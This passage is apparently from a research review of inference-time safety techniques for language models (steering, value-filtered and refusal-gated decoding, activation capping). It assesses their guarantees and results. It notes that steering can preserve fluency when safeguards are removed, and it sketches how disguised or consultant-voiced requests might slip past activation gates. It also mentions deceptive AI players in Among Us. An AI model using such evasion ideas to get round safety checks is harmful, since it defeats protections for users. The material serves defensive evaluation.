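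A well-chosen fixed strength could still compete with In-Distribution Steering. On the refusal task, a strength of 1 worked better in three of the six models and had lower perplexity in all six. The adaptive method's main advantage may be that one group of settings worked reasonably well across models and tasks. The refusal results also don't show a gain in safety. In the published example, Gemma-2-2B under In-Distribution Steering fluently explained how to mislead a doctor into prescribing amphetamines, while the answer under MERA broke into repeated fragments. A method that preserves coherence can therefore also help someone trying to remove a safeguard.

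The distance measure also ignores about 60% of the variation in activations, and it would probably score Finlayson and colleagues' random vectors as normal. Their own basin-based method of choosing the strength depends on how the layers respond. *Spherical Steering* uses a simpler limit, rotating activations so that their length never changes. On several multiple-choice tests, it scored about 10% higher than methods that add a vector, but a rotated activation can still point in a direction that ordinary text never produces.

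### Limiting changes to answers that were already safe

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, set a limit on how often a decoding rule may disturb a safe answer. Their rule uses a value function:

V(text so far) = probability that the original model's finished answer will be safe

At each step, the method excludes every token that would bring V below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is constrained decoding that uses a graded score instead of a strict rule. Unlike VGB, it never backtracks and doesn't try to reproduce the model's own distribution over safe answers.

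Suppose the original model answers a certain prompt safely with probability p. The chance that the filter would have interfered with one of those safe answers is at most

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If p = 0.9, a threshold of 0.3 would disturb at most 4.8% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11.1%. For a jailbreak that succeeds half the time, p = 0.5, and the limit for a threshold of 0.3 rises to 43%.

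The proof tracks the odds that the answer will be unsafe, (1 − V)/V, as the model writes. Among answers that turn out safe, these odds form a martingale, meaning that their expected next value always equals their current one. They start at (1 − p)/p and are never negative, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that they ever reach K times their starting value is at most 1/K. The filter acts when V falls below c, which is when the odds pass (1 − c)/c, so the limit is the starting odds divided by (1 − c)/c.

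The formula doesn't depend on the length of the answer, whereas a gate with a fixed chance of a false alarm at each token would be more likely to interfere with longer answers. The value function avoids this because it already accounts for everything the model might still write.

The limit holds only if V is exact, but a classifier has to estimate V from the model's activations. Einbinder and colleagues adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe answers so that no more than a chosen share α of them would trigger the filter. This restores a guarantee on average for new prompts from the same source, but not for an attacker's prompts, which may look quite different. It also limits only false alarms, not harmful answers that get through. On harmful answers, Einbinder and colleagues prove that with an exact V, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe answer to any prompt, and that this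 chance stays at or above c as the model writes. Neither result promises a large improvement, and if c is 0.3, the chance of an unsafe answer could still be as high as 70%.

The program may also write a token that scores below the threshold, because it draws only a limited number of candidates and takes the highest-scoring one if none passes.

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. One experiment compared it with controlled decoding, which makes tokens with higher safety scores more probable but doesn't exclude any:

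| Prompt set | Safe answers the filter may disturb (α) | Harmless, no intervention | Harmless, controlled decoding | Harmless, value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |

The filter produced more harmless answers on all three sets, but its limits on false alarms were very loose. A guarantee that it will disturb no more than 85% of safe answers offers little protection. To make the two methods comparable, the researchers ran controlled decoding at the gentlest setting they had tried. Adding random noise to the safety scores lowered the filter's harmless share by at most 8.5 percentage points, so the method doesn't seem to need very precise scores.

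A disturbed answer can still be good. Across a range of settings, the filter's answers stayed closer in meaning to the original model's than the other methods' answers did, and were about as helpful or better. But the same Llama model labeled the classifier's training data for safety and judged the final answers, so the classifier and the evaluation could share its mistakes.

Refusal-gated decoding leaves most answers entirely to the original sampler. Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) designed it for high-temperature sampling, which makes text more varied but refusals less reliable. The program first has the model write an answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the program deletes it and samples an answer from the original prompt as usual; otherwise, it returns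 the refusal.

When the program deletes the trial text, nothing from it remains in the context. The new answer has the same distribution as it would without the method, so the KL divergence for that prompt is zero. When the program returns a refusal, the text is the model's own most probable answer, so the method avoids the awkward half-refusals that can result from mixing two models' probabilities.

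Howard and colleagues tested seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave when always choosing the most probable token. The gate raised this to 98.3%. The improvement matters more if a user can try repeatedly. In ten attempts, ordinary sampling produced at least one coherent answer to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts a model would normally refuse, depending on the model, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with the gate. The gate typically made requests that the model didn't refuse take only 2.2% to 4.3% longer.

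A short trial is usually enough because refusals are so uniform. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". Across all the tests, though, the gate missed about 20% of that model's refusals, mostly because they were worded differently. After these misses, about four fifths of the answers the model sampled were still not compliant.

This method can only preserve a decision that the model already makes. It doesn't help if a jailbreak makes the model's most probable answer harmful, and it also preserves unnecessary refusals. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the experiments provide little evidence about longer answers that start harmlessly and become harmful later.

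*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* presents a method that limits how far steering moves a model from its original behavior. At each step, the program compares the steered next-token probabilities with the original ones and weakens the steering if the result looks implausible. This improved accuracy on instruction-following tests by up to 6.5% over other methods. The same check could undermine safety steering, because an original model that is about to comply with a harmful request gives a refusal low probability. The program might then weaken the steering just when it is needed.

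### Fooling the gate, and longer tasks

The main experiments on these methods didn't include attackers who knew how a gate worked and tried to avoid it. Gates that read activations may be especially vulnerable to disguised requests. In Goyal and Daumé's plots, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless ones, so a classifier trained on openly harmful text might miss them. Capping could have a similar weakness. An attacker might ask for dangerous advice in the voice of a consultant or analyst, roles that are already near the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues rarely saw harmful answers near that end, but they didn't test attacks written to exploit this weakness.

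Long tasks are another gap in the evidence. Herbster and colleagues came closest to filling it, using the game Among Us, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. They steered only the two secret opponents, played by Llama, towards honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method, so the steering clearly had an effect over a long game with several models. But players who become less capable also lose more often, and the target method had badly damaged Llama's ordinary answers. The mirror method's 80% is therefore better evidence that honesty was the cause.

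A game is very different from a software task in which an agent edits files for hours. Even a gate that wrongly acts on one token in 10,000 would make ten unnecessary changes in 100,000 tokens. Most would probably do no harm, but an altered file name or number could affect everything after it, as the wrong counter did in Serval's experiment. Average fluency could look normal either way, so a developer would need to count completed tasks with and without the method.

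### Do developers steer the models they deploy?

Anthropic's published work on steering describes research and testing. Its work on activation capping includes experiments on other companies' open-weight models and a public demonstration in which people can chat with a capped model. Lu and colleagues say that using such interventions in production remains a challenge. Anthropic also used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, according to the model's system card. Apple researchers helped develop DSAS and tested it on Qwen and Gemma models rather than on an Apple product. OpenAI lets customers set a logit bias, but its guide describes this as a way to change word choice.

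None of these documents describes a developer steering activations or biasing tokens for safety in a model the public uses. But there are too few documents to show that no developer does this, and a company could add a cap or a bias without announcing it.

Monitoring reads a model's activations without changing them, so it can't make the model's next sentence less coherent, though a false alarm might end a conversation or send it to a human reviewer. Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the Assistant Axis as a live warning of drift. Capping uses the same measurement but then alters the activation. A developer could therefore run the monitor alone and count how often the cap would have acted on ordinary conversations before switching it on.
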